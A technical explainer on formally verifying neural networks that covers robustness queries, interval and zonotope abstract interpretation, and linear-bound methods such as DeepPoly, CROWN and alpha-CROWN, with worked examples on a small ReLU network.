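# Precision and Scale in Neural Network Verification: Bound Propagation, Abstract Interpretation and Branch and Bound

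## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a precise statement about a trained network, such as "no change of up to 0.1 in the brightness of any pixel alters the label of this image", and tries either to prove it for every input it covers or to find an input that breaks it. Engineers ordinarily check a network by running it only on examples and counting the mistakes. Research groups have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

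One can prove that some ordinary programs are fully correct, for example that a program always computes the factorial of its input. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls this goal unrealistic for deep learning. People train networks to recognize pictures of cats because nobody has a mathematical definition of such a picture. Verifiers therefore try to prove narrower properties that someone can state mathematically.

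### The network as a function

A feed-forward network is a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. In much of the verification literature, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron with a positive input is active and outputs that input unchanged, while one with a negative input is inactive and outputs zero.

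Either way the neuron does something linear. If one fixes which neurons are active, the whole network collapses into a single linear function of its input (plus a constant), so a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Here is a network small enough to analyse by hand, which will serve as the example from here on:

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1].

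### The query

A verification query has three parts: a network f, an input region X and an output condition Y. The verifier must show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use this form throughout their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and it covers many properties. Albarghouthi gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. The property is that "do nothing" should score low when the intruder is distant and slow. X contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. Y requires the score for "do nothing" to be below 1,500.

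For the example network, the region is the square of all (x1, x2) with both coordinates in [−1, 1], and the query is to prove that y is at most 2.5. To see whether that is true, go through the four combinations of active and inactive neurons:

- Both active: y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- Only the first active: y = x1 + x2, at most 2.
- Only the second active: y = x1 − x2, at most 2.
- Neither active: y = 0.

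So y never exceeds 2, and it cannot be negative because it is a sum of two ReLU outputs. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), both neurons become active and y = 2·x1 takes every value from 0 to 2. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2], and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Verification tools usually receive the property in negated form. In VNN-LIB, the format in which VNN-COMP states its problems, the user describes a counterexample to the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format a formal meaning, in which a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true at once. For the example, the assertions would be that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 and that y is greater than 2.5. If the query is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the property holds. An answer of "satisfiable" comes with an input that violates the property.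 The competition adds a time limit to each query and calls the two together an instance. A tool scores zero points on an instance if it runs out of time or returns "unknown" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Local robustness

The most studied property is local robustness. Take a classifier that computes one score fₖ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score, and take an input x whose class is t. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

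fₜ(x′) > fₖ(x′) for every class k ≠ t and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, which here is the largest change in any single coordinate. Each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the input region is a box centred on x. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, the box has 784 dimensions.

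With ten classes the output condition consists of nine inequalities. Verifiers fold them into one number, the margin:

m(x′) = the smallest of the differences fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′), over all k ≠ t.

The network is robust at x exactly when the minimum of m over the box is positive (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, 2026). Because the differences are linear in the scores, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) simplifies the problem by adding them to the network as an extra layer. The result is an ordinary network whose outputs must all stay above zero.

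Deciding whether the true minimum is positive is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so many verifiers instead compute a guaranteed lower bound L on the minimum. If L is positive, the minimum is too, which proves robustness. For example, if the true minimum margin is 0.3, a verifier that computes L = 0.1 proves that the network is robust, while one that computes L = −0.4 can neither prove nor refute it. A refutation requires an actual input in the box with a margin of zero or less.

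There are two conventions for the class t. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use the correct label of x, while *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the label the network assigns to x. Under the second convention, a network that classifies a 7 as a 1 everywhere in the box counts as robust. A proof of robustness then shows only that the prediction is stable across the box, and accuracy has to be checked separately.

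### Sound, complete and precise

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Definitions vary slightly. Liu and colleagues define soundness only for the answer "holds", whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.

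Precision, or tightness, is how close the computed output bounds are to the true output range. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) measures the upper bound's error as the computed upper bound minus the true maximum, and the lower bound's error as the difference between the computed lower bound and the true minimum.

Suppose a sound verifier computes that y in the example is at most 3. This bound is correct, since the maximum of y is 2, but it is too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown" even though the property is true. Its bound is 1 above the maximum. If the error had been 0.4, the bound would have been 2.4 and the verifier would have proved the property. The precision needed depends on the query. A bound of 3 is enough to prove that y is at most 5, but is far too loose to prove that y is at most 2.01.

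A complete verifier will eventually give an answer, but it may take longer than anyone is prepared to wait. Troxell and colleagues built networks that are robust by construction. In one family, the hidden neurons come in pairs, and at every input in the region at least one neuron of each pair is active. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the score of the correct class. That score is therefore always positive throughout the region, while every other class scores zero. A person can check this argument in a few lines. The verifiers were given 14 such instances, with 600 seconds for each, on a 32-core server without the graphics processors that most of these tools run better with. The complete verifier Marabou gave the right answer on 2, NeuralSAT on 6, and alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, on 13. With a longer limit, many of the rest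 might have been solved within fifteen minutes, or they might have taken days. Another tool, PyRAT, solved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, so the difficulty depends on the method as well as on the network.

A sampling test draws inputs at random from the region, runs the network on each and reports "holds" if none of them violates the condition. It is not sound, because it can report "holds" for a false property. In the earlier example, the property "y is at most 1.99" is false, but the violating inputs form a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1 that covers only about 0.25% of the square. There is about a 78% chance that a hundred random inputs all miss this strip, in which case the test wrongly reports "holds". The test is not complete either, because no number of passing samples can prove that a true property holds.

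### Why passing tests leave the rest of the region open

A test covers only finitely many of the region's infinitely many inputs. In two dimensions, a few thousand samples would almost surely find the strip, but random sampling can become far less effective as the input dimension grows. If a network fails only when every input coordinate lies in the upper half of its permitted interval, a random sample with 25 coordinates hits the failure about once in 34 million tries. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the odds are roughly one in 10²³⁶. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) contains a similar theorem for classifiers. Under its assumptions, the chance that random noise changes the class falls exponentially with the input dimension, even when the noise is much larger than the smallest change an attacker would need.

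The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, staying inside the region. It finds many counterexamples quickly, and verifiers often run it before they attempt a proof, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs, to misclassify certain points chosen in advance and to be robust everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. This left 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the misclassified areas were very thin, with the planted points on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input they could find, in regions with radius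 0.5 and 0.2. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state that an unsuccessful attack does not imply that the property holds.

Evaluating a network at finitely many points can help prove a bound if something is known about the function between those points. The example network is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, so y is convex, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The four corners of the square give y = 2, 2, 0 and 0, so y is at most 2 on the whole square. Trained networks generally have negative weights as well and are not convex, so this method rarely applies. Even when it does, a box with 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to evaluate.

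### Cheap enclosures and exact analysis

A verifier thus has to reason about all inputs in the region together, and it can do so in two basic ways. One is to compute a relaxation, a simpler set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs and may contain others. If the whole set satisfies the output condition, so does the network. *When to Trust AI* (2023) lists the usual shapes in order of increasing precision, from intervals through zonotopes to polytopes, and describes the choice among them as a balance between precision and the size of network the verifier can handle.

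The verification methods that use the least compute can give very loose bounds. Troxell and colleagues compared the smallest margin they could find by sampling with the lower bound from interval analysis, which keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. On 16 instances from a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, the gap was at least 200,000 times the size of the sampled margin, which makes the bound, though sound, useless for the query.

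The other way is exact analysis, and the hand proof above is a small example. That proof had four cases because both neurons are unstable, meaning that each can receive a negative or a positive input within the region. A neuron whose input stays on one side of zero needs no case split. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many of these combinations may never occur, but a complete verifier has to exclude or bound every one, singly or in groups. Methods that use less computation are meant to avoid most of that work. In the example, such a method succeeds if its upper bound on y is between 2 and 2.5.

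## Interval and zonotope analysis

Interval analysis and zonotope analysis both compute relaxations and are forms of abstract interpretation, a general method for proving facts about a program without running it on every input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the method in 1977. It requires an abstract domain, a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly, such as boxes. Each operation in the program is replaced with a version that takes a shape and returns a shape. The new version must be sound, meaning that if a point lies in the input shape, the result of the original operation on that point lies in the output shape. Sound operations stay sound when chained, so a verifier needs only one rule for each type of layer to pass a shape through a network of any depth. It then checks whether the whole output shape satisfies the output condition.

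Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of shape. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) and a layer that computes 2·x1 − x2. The goal is to prove that the result is at least −2, which is true because the smallest result on the four points is −1. The smallest box around the points also contains (0, 3), where the result is −3, so boxes cannot prove the property. A zonotope, here a six-sided shape with parallel opposite sides, fits the points more closely and gives a lower bound of exactly −2, just enough to prove the property.

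### Intervals

In the interval domain, each neuron has just a lower and an upper bound. In the affine part of a layer, which applies the weights and adds the constants, an input in [l, u] with a positive weight w adds w·l to the neuron's lower bound and w·u to its upper bound. If w is negative, the input adds w·u to the lower bound and w·l to the upper bound. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so it can be applied to each end of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

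On the example network, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the rules give:

- z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2], and so does z2 = x1 − x2.
- ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) each lie in [0, 2].
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) lies in [0, 4].

The true range of y is [0, 2]. The bounds on z1, z2 and the two ReLU outputs are exact, and the error comes only from the final sum. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to be 2. That requires x2 = 1 for z1 and x2 = −1 for z2, which no single input can satisfy. Interval analysis does not account for z1 and z2 sharing their inputs. Albarghouthi gives a simpler case, a network that computes x − x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rules return [−1, 1].

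These errors can compound from layer to layer. Suppose a network repeats the first layer of the example with no ReLUs in between. Two layers turn (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range doubles every two layers. The interval bounds double at every layer, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. This compounding is probably a large part of why Troxell and colleagues found such enormous gaps on MNIST networks.

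How loose the bounds are depends on both the function and how the network computes it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two small ReLU networks that compute the same function, a ramp that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. For x in [0, 1], interval analysis returns the true range [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other.

### Zonotopes

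A zonotope describes every neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms e1, e2, and so on, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

v = c + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + ap·ep

All neurons share the same noise terms, which is how the zonotope records that two neurons depend on the same input. The value of v ranges from c minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients to c plus that sum. A box of radius ε around an image is a zonotope with one noise term per pixel, each with coefficient ε, so the analysis starts from an exact description of the input region.

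Affine layers are exact too. The verifier applies the weights to the centres and to the coefficients of each noise term, so x − x evaluates to 0. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2.

Zonotopes lose precision at ReLU. If a neuron's bounds l and u show that it is always active, its formula is unchanged, and if they show that it is always inactive, its formula becomes 0. If the neuron is unstable, with l below zero and u above, the graph of ReLU has a bend that no zonotope can represent exactly. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents the verifier DeepZ, which encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope λ.

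For any λ between 0 and 1, the line λ·z lies on or below the graph. The gap between the line and the graph, ReLU(z) − λ·z, is zero at z = 0 and grows towards both ends of the interval. It is −λ·l at the left end and (1 − λ)·u at the right end. The upper line has to clear the larger of these. A steeper slope widens the gap on the left and narrows it on the right, so the strip between the lines is thinnest when the two gaps are equal:

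−λ·l = (1 − λ)·u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The strip then has a height of −u·l/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative. Any point in the strip lies within half that height of its middle line. The verifier can therefore write the output with one new noise term:

ReLU(z) = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

For every z in [l, u], some value of e_new between −1 and 1 makes the equation true. Singh and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the area of the strip among all zonotope rules that change only the neuron's own formula. Setting λ = 0 instead would give the interval [0, u]. With l = −2 and u = 2, that box has an area of 8, and the DeepZ strip has an area of 4.

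In the example both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

ReLU(z1) = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
ReLU(z2) = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The absolute values of y's coefficients add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the interval bound of 4 because the e2 terms cancel. The lower bound is worse because the strip includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. Of the two domains, only zonotopes can prove that y is at most 3.5 and only intervals can prove that y is at least −0.5, so neither is always better. A verifier can run both and keep the better bound on each side, which gives [0, 3] here. This still does not prove the original query, that y is at most 2.5.

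The remaining error arises because the zonotope treats the new noise terms e3 and e4 as independent. When x1 = 1, the outputs of the two ReLUs lie (1 + x2)/2 and (1 − x2)/2 above their lower lines, and these distances always add up to 1. The zonotope allows both distances to be 1 at once, for a total of 2, which accounts for the whole difference between the bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2.

The same approach works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues use the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u for both lines. Unlike ReLU, a sigmoid has no straight segments, so every neuron whose input can vary adds a noise term.

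### Memory and time

Interval analysis stores two numbers per neuron, and a pass through the network takes about as much arithmetic as running it twice. One run computes the centres of the intervals, and the other uses the absolute values of the weights to compute their half-widths. Zonotope analysis stores a centre and a coefficient for every noise term. For an MNIST image with 784 varying pixels and 1,000 unstable neurons in the earlier layers, that is up to 1,785 numbers per neuron. A fully connected layer applies its weights to each of the 1,785 columns, so it does roughly 900 times as much arithmetic as under interval analysis. The ReLU rule takes little arithmetic by comparison, and its running time is proportional to the number of noise terms.

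The amount of computation also depends on the query. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, and every unstable neuron adds a noise term that the analysis has to track through all later layers. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers limit this growth in practice by occasionally removing some noise terms. To stay sound, they have to widen the zonotope to compensate, which makes the analysis less precise.

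### AI2 and DeepZ

Gehr and colleagues extended abstract interpretation to convolutional networks with their system AI2, which they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their largest convolutional network had 53,000 neurons and their largest fully connected one had 1,800. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 proved robustness properties within a few minutes, while the complete verifier Reluplex took hours on the same properties. Given enough time, however, Reluplex would also settle the queries that AI2 leaves undecided. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes.

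The input regions in these tests were smaller than the usual ε-box. Gehr and colleagues let each pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ become brighter, independently of the others, and kept all other pixels fixed. They used six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085. In their example image of an 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change even at the largest δ. A result for δ = 0.085 therefore provides little evidence about robustness at ε = 0.085.

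For an unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope in two at zero, treated each part separately and enclosed both results in a new zonotope. DeepZ replaced these steps with the formula derived above. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found AI2 significantly slower and less precise than DeepZ. DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, an early verifier based on linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. It also rounds its coefficients outwards, so that floating-point rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

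Singh and colleagues then ran DeepZ on much larger networks, using full ε-boxes around the first 100 test images of each collection:

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Proved robust | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
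| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The first three rows are for a single network and show that as ε grows, the verifier proves fewer images robust and takes longer. All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which rewards a network for having tight bounds, so the results do not carry over to ordinary networks of the same size. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, write that on ordinarily trained networks, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images that attacks fail to break. DeepZ also did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, proving robustness for only half of the images at an ε of 0.006, which is about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a digital photograph.

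Some verifiers still use zonotopes. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, can combine them with intervals, and it is the tool that solved all 14 instances built by Troxell and colleagues. It also has a version of the zonotope domain that adds linear constraints on the noise terms to exclude combinations that no input produces. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, began as a toolbox for computing which states a physical system can reach, and now also applies its zonotope methods to neural networks. Both tools split a query into smaller ones when a single pass cannot decide it.

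### What interval analysis can certify in principle

Provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 is over 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for provably robust ones, according to *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This gap raises the question of whether interval analysis is too crude to prove any accurate network robust.

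Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, for every box in the region, lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. When the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. By the new theorem, interval analysis, the method that needs the least computation, is also enough to certify the approximation.

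The proof constructs the network explicitly. It cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and lays a fine grid over the inputs. Each slice is a sum of small bumps, which are networks that output 1 on a block of the grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points. The sum is capped at 1, so the interval bounds for a slice stay within [0, 1]. On a given box, slices well below the minimum of f are exactly 1 and slices well above the maximum are exactly 0. Slices in between take both values somewhere in the box. Only a few slices next to the minimum and the maximum add any error.

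The drawback is size. With ten grid points per pixel, a grid over MNIST images has 10⁷⁸⁴ points. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most common activation functions, and their construction is exponential as well. They also showed that no efficient general construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Suppose one could quickly turn any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds. A single interval pass over the new network would then give the approximate output range of the old one. For a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, finding that range to within any error below 1/2 is harder than the NP-complete problems. (With an allowed error of 1/2 it is trivial, because 1/2 is always an acceptable answer for both ends.)

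Mirman and colleagues, the same three researchers who had proved the positive theorem, also found a limit of interval analysis that larger networks cannot overcome. It appears with just three points on a line, where the network should output a negative number at −2 and 2 and a positive number at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but interval analysis cannot prove it for any ReLU network, whatever its size.

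Such a network is continuous, so its output must be 0 at −1 and at 1, where the class changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, some interval strictly between those inputs has interval bounds that include that output. So some interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) has bounds that include 0. Some radius r below 1 is large enough for [−r, r] to contain [a, b]. Interval bounds can only widen when the input interval does, so the bounds for [−r, r] also include 0 and the proof at radius r fails.

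The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow an error δ and let the network depend on it. For the three points, take f(x) = 1 − |x| between −2 and 2, and let it rise again outside. Within 0.99 of each point, f stays at least 0.01 away from zero, so a network with δ below 0.01 has bounds tight enough for the proof. A radius of 0.999 needs a more precise network. For every radius below 1 there is a network that interval analysis can certify, but no single network works for all of these radii. Hwang and colleagues avoid this limit by working with the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. A class boundary can then fall between two neighbouring numbers, and they prove that for any robust classifier on such numbers, interval analysis can certify some network that makes identical predictions.

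The limit is more severe for networks with a single hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and show that interval analysis cannot certify any single-hidden-layer network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. At radius 0.5, this means nine points, even though the regions around neighboring points are 1 unit apart. The result does not apply to the networks of Baader and colleagues because they have more layers.

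Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the accuracy gap on image benchmarks. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because it rules out only proofs that reach the class boundary. Benchmarks use a fixed radius that is usually much smaller than half the distance between images of different classes. At such a radius, the theorem of Baader and colleagues still guarantees a suitable network whenever a robust classifier exists, but the network may be far too large to build, and ordinary training may never find it.

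## Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

A zonotope encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. DeepPoly and CROWN allow the two lines to have different slopes. They bound every neuron above and below by linear functions, then substitute these functions backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the output, each a linear function of the inputs. The maximum or minimum of a linear function over a box has a simple closed form.

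CROWN and DeepPoly appeared about two months apart. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* as a successor to Fast-Lin, which several of them had published earlier that year. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* as a successor to DeepZ.

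### Two lines for each ReLU

For an unstable neuron whose input z lies in [l, u], the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the lowest possible upper line. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, so it cannot pass below this one in between.

The lower line goes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

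ReLU(z) ≥ α·z.

No single slope is best for the lower line. Slope 0 is exact for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, while any slope in between is exact only at z = 0. Using both the slope-0 and slope-1 lines would be more precise, but an expression containing p ReLU outputs with positive coefficients could then have up to 2ᵖ different lower bounds, because each output can take either line. Singh and colleagues therefore keep only one lower line per neuron.

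*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). DeepZ uses the same two lines, so the two verifiers are equally precise on ReLU networks. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had already derived the same procedure from the theory of linear programming.

DeepPoly and CROWN instead choose a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower line, whichever leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. Slope 0 gives an area of u(u − l)/2 and slope 1 gives −l(u − l)/2, so they use slope 0 if the interval extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 if it extends further above. For l = −1 and u = 3, slope 1 gives an area of 2, while the strip used by DeepZ and Fast-Lin has an area of 3.

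### Backward substitution

Suppose the verifier already knows l and u for every hidden neuron. It computes an upper bound on an output as follows:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output. If the neuron is always active, put in its input z, and if it is always inactive, put in 0. If it is unstable, put in the upper line when its coefficient is positive and the lower line when its coefficient is negative.
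3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus its constant, and add up the coefficients that belong to the same neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Replace each input with its largest value if its coefficient is positive and with its smallest value if it is negative.

The procedure for a lower bound is the same, except that the two lines in step 2 are swapped, as are the two values in step 5. The coefficient's sign matters because a term such as −3·ReLU(z) is largest when ReLU(z) is smallest, so an upper bound on the term needs a lower bound on the ReLU.

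In the example network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1. Both coefficients in y are positive, and the substitution gives:

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)
= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, as they did in the zonotope analysis, which also gave an upper bound of 3. For the lower bound, using the same slope α for both neurons gives y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1, which is at least −2α. Slope 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. Slope 0.5 gives −1, the same as the zonotope, and slope 1 gives −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0.

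Step 3 matters more in deeper networks. The example is in fact the first part of a network that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. Write h1 and h2 for the two ReLU outputs. The next layer computes their sum s = h1 + h2 (the y of the example) and their difference d = h1 − h2, and the network has two outputs:

o1 = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) + 1
o2 = ReLU(d)

Backward substitution shows that s lies in [0, 3] and d in [−2, 2], so the neuron for s is always active and the one for d is unstable. The upper bound on o1 is then:

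o1 ≤ s + (0.5·d + 1) + 1
= 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2
≤ 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 4
= x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
≤ 5.5

The true maximum is 5. Interval analysis gives 7, and bounding s and ReLU(d) separately, by 3 and 2, would give 6. The bound improves from 6 to 5.5 because the verifier collects coefficients before choosing lines. The neuron h2 has coefficient 1 in s and −0.5 in 0.5·d, so the verifier has to bound only the remaining 0.5·h2.

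The same network shows why verifiers subtract the scores before they compute bounds. Let o1 and o2 be the scores of two classes, where the goal is to prove that o1 is always larger. Separate bounds give o1 at least 1 and o2 at most 2, which prove only that o1 − o2 is at least −1. If the verifier instead applies backward substitution to o1 − o2, the ReLU(d) terms cancel and leave s + 1, which is at least 1, so the property holds.

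The verifier computes the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons with the same procedure, treating each neuron in the first layer as an output, then each neuron in the second layer, and so on. Loose bounds in an early layer make the bounds in later layers looser, because they widen the gap between the lines and make more neurons unstable.

Linear bounds are exact for a chain of linear functions, as Boetius and colleagues point out, so all the error comes from the ReLUs. Backward substitution would return the true range for the 20 layers without ReLUs in the previous section, where the interval bounds were 1,024 times too wide.

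### Cost in depth and width

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding one neuron in layer k means multiplying a row of coefficients by k weight matrices, which takes about k·n² operations. Bounding all n neurons in the layer takes about k·n³ operations, and the total over all layers grows as m²·n³, the bound Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN. Doubling the depth therefore requires about four times as many operations, and doubling the width about eight times as many. Interval analysis needs only about m·n² operations. With seven layers of 1,024 neurons, backward substitution does roughly 4,000 times as much arithmetic. The operation count for zonotope analysis grows at the same rate as for backward substitution if a fixed share of the neurons is unstable.

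Most of this work goes into bounding the hidden neurons. A backward pass for one output takes about as many operations as an interval pass, but the verifier has to run a similar pass for every neuron before that output. Singh and colleagues describe two ways to save time, both of which lose precision. The verifier can carry out the full substitution only for selected neurons, or stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and use the numerical bounds stored there.

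### Where DeepPoly and CROWN differ

On ReLU networks, DeepPoly and CROWN use the same backward substitution and nearly the same slope rule, so they usually produce the same bounds apart from rounding. The rules differ only when u = −l, which makes the two areas equal. DeepPoly then uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. This happens in the example, where DeepPoly returns [0, 3] and CROWN returns [−2, 3], but it is unlikely with trained weights.

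DeepPoly, which comes from program analysis, is an abstract domain that stores two linear constraints and two numerical bounds for every neuron. Its rule for each type of layer is proved sound. CROWN comes from machine learning research on adversarial examples and was originally designed to find the largest radius at which an image is provably robust. Zhang and colleagues do this by binary search, repeating the analysis for each trial radius ε. They also cover regions other than boxes, such as Euclidean balls.

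Zhang and colleagues derive their bounds for exact real numbers and do not correct for floating-point errors, whereas DeepPoly accounts for these errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. If such an interval contains both negative and positive numbers, the sign rule cannot select a line, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical bounds instead.

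For the sigmoid, the lines themselves differ. When the input can be negative or positive, CROWN draws its upper line from the left end of the curve to a point of tangency further right, which it finds by binary search. DeepPoly draws its upper line through the right end, using the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. For inputs between −2 and 2, CROWN's upper line is never more than 0.06 above the sigmoid, while DeepPoly's is 0.34 above it at the left end.

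### Optimising the slopes: alpha-CROWN

The smallest area at each neuron does not always lead to the best bound on the output. Suppose the query for the example network is to prove that y is at least x1. This is true, because y − x1 always equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, the lower bound on y − x1 is

−|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

DeepPoly sets both slopes to 0 and CROWN sets both to 1. Both choices give a bound of −1, which is too loose for the proof. Setting both slopes to 0.5 gives a bound of 0, which is enough. The best slopes for the lower bound on y alone are 0, so the right choice depends on the query.

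*Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, a method now called alpha-CROWN. The verifier starts with initial slopes, such as CROWN's, and computes the bound by backward substitution. It then calculates how the bound would change with each slope, moves every slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and brings any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. It repeats this until it proves the property or reaches its step limit. In the last example, both slopes start at 1, and two steps of 0.25 lower them to 0.5, which raises the bound from −1 to 0.

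Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop optimising at any point and still have a sound bound. A poor optimisation only makes the bound looser. Optimising the slopes takes extra time because each step requires running another backward substitution and calculating its derivatives.

Optimising the slopes can improve upper bounds as well as lower ones, because an upper bound uses a neuron's lower line when that neuron's coefficient is negative. It does not help with the original query, that y is at most 2.5. The upper bound of 3 uses only the two upper lines, which have no free slope, and no method that bounds each neuron separately can prove a bound below 3.

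### General networks and graphics processors

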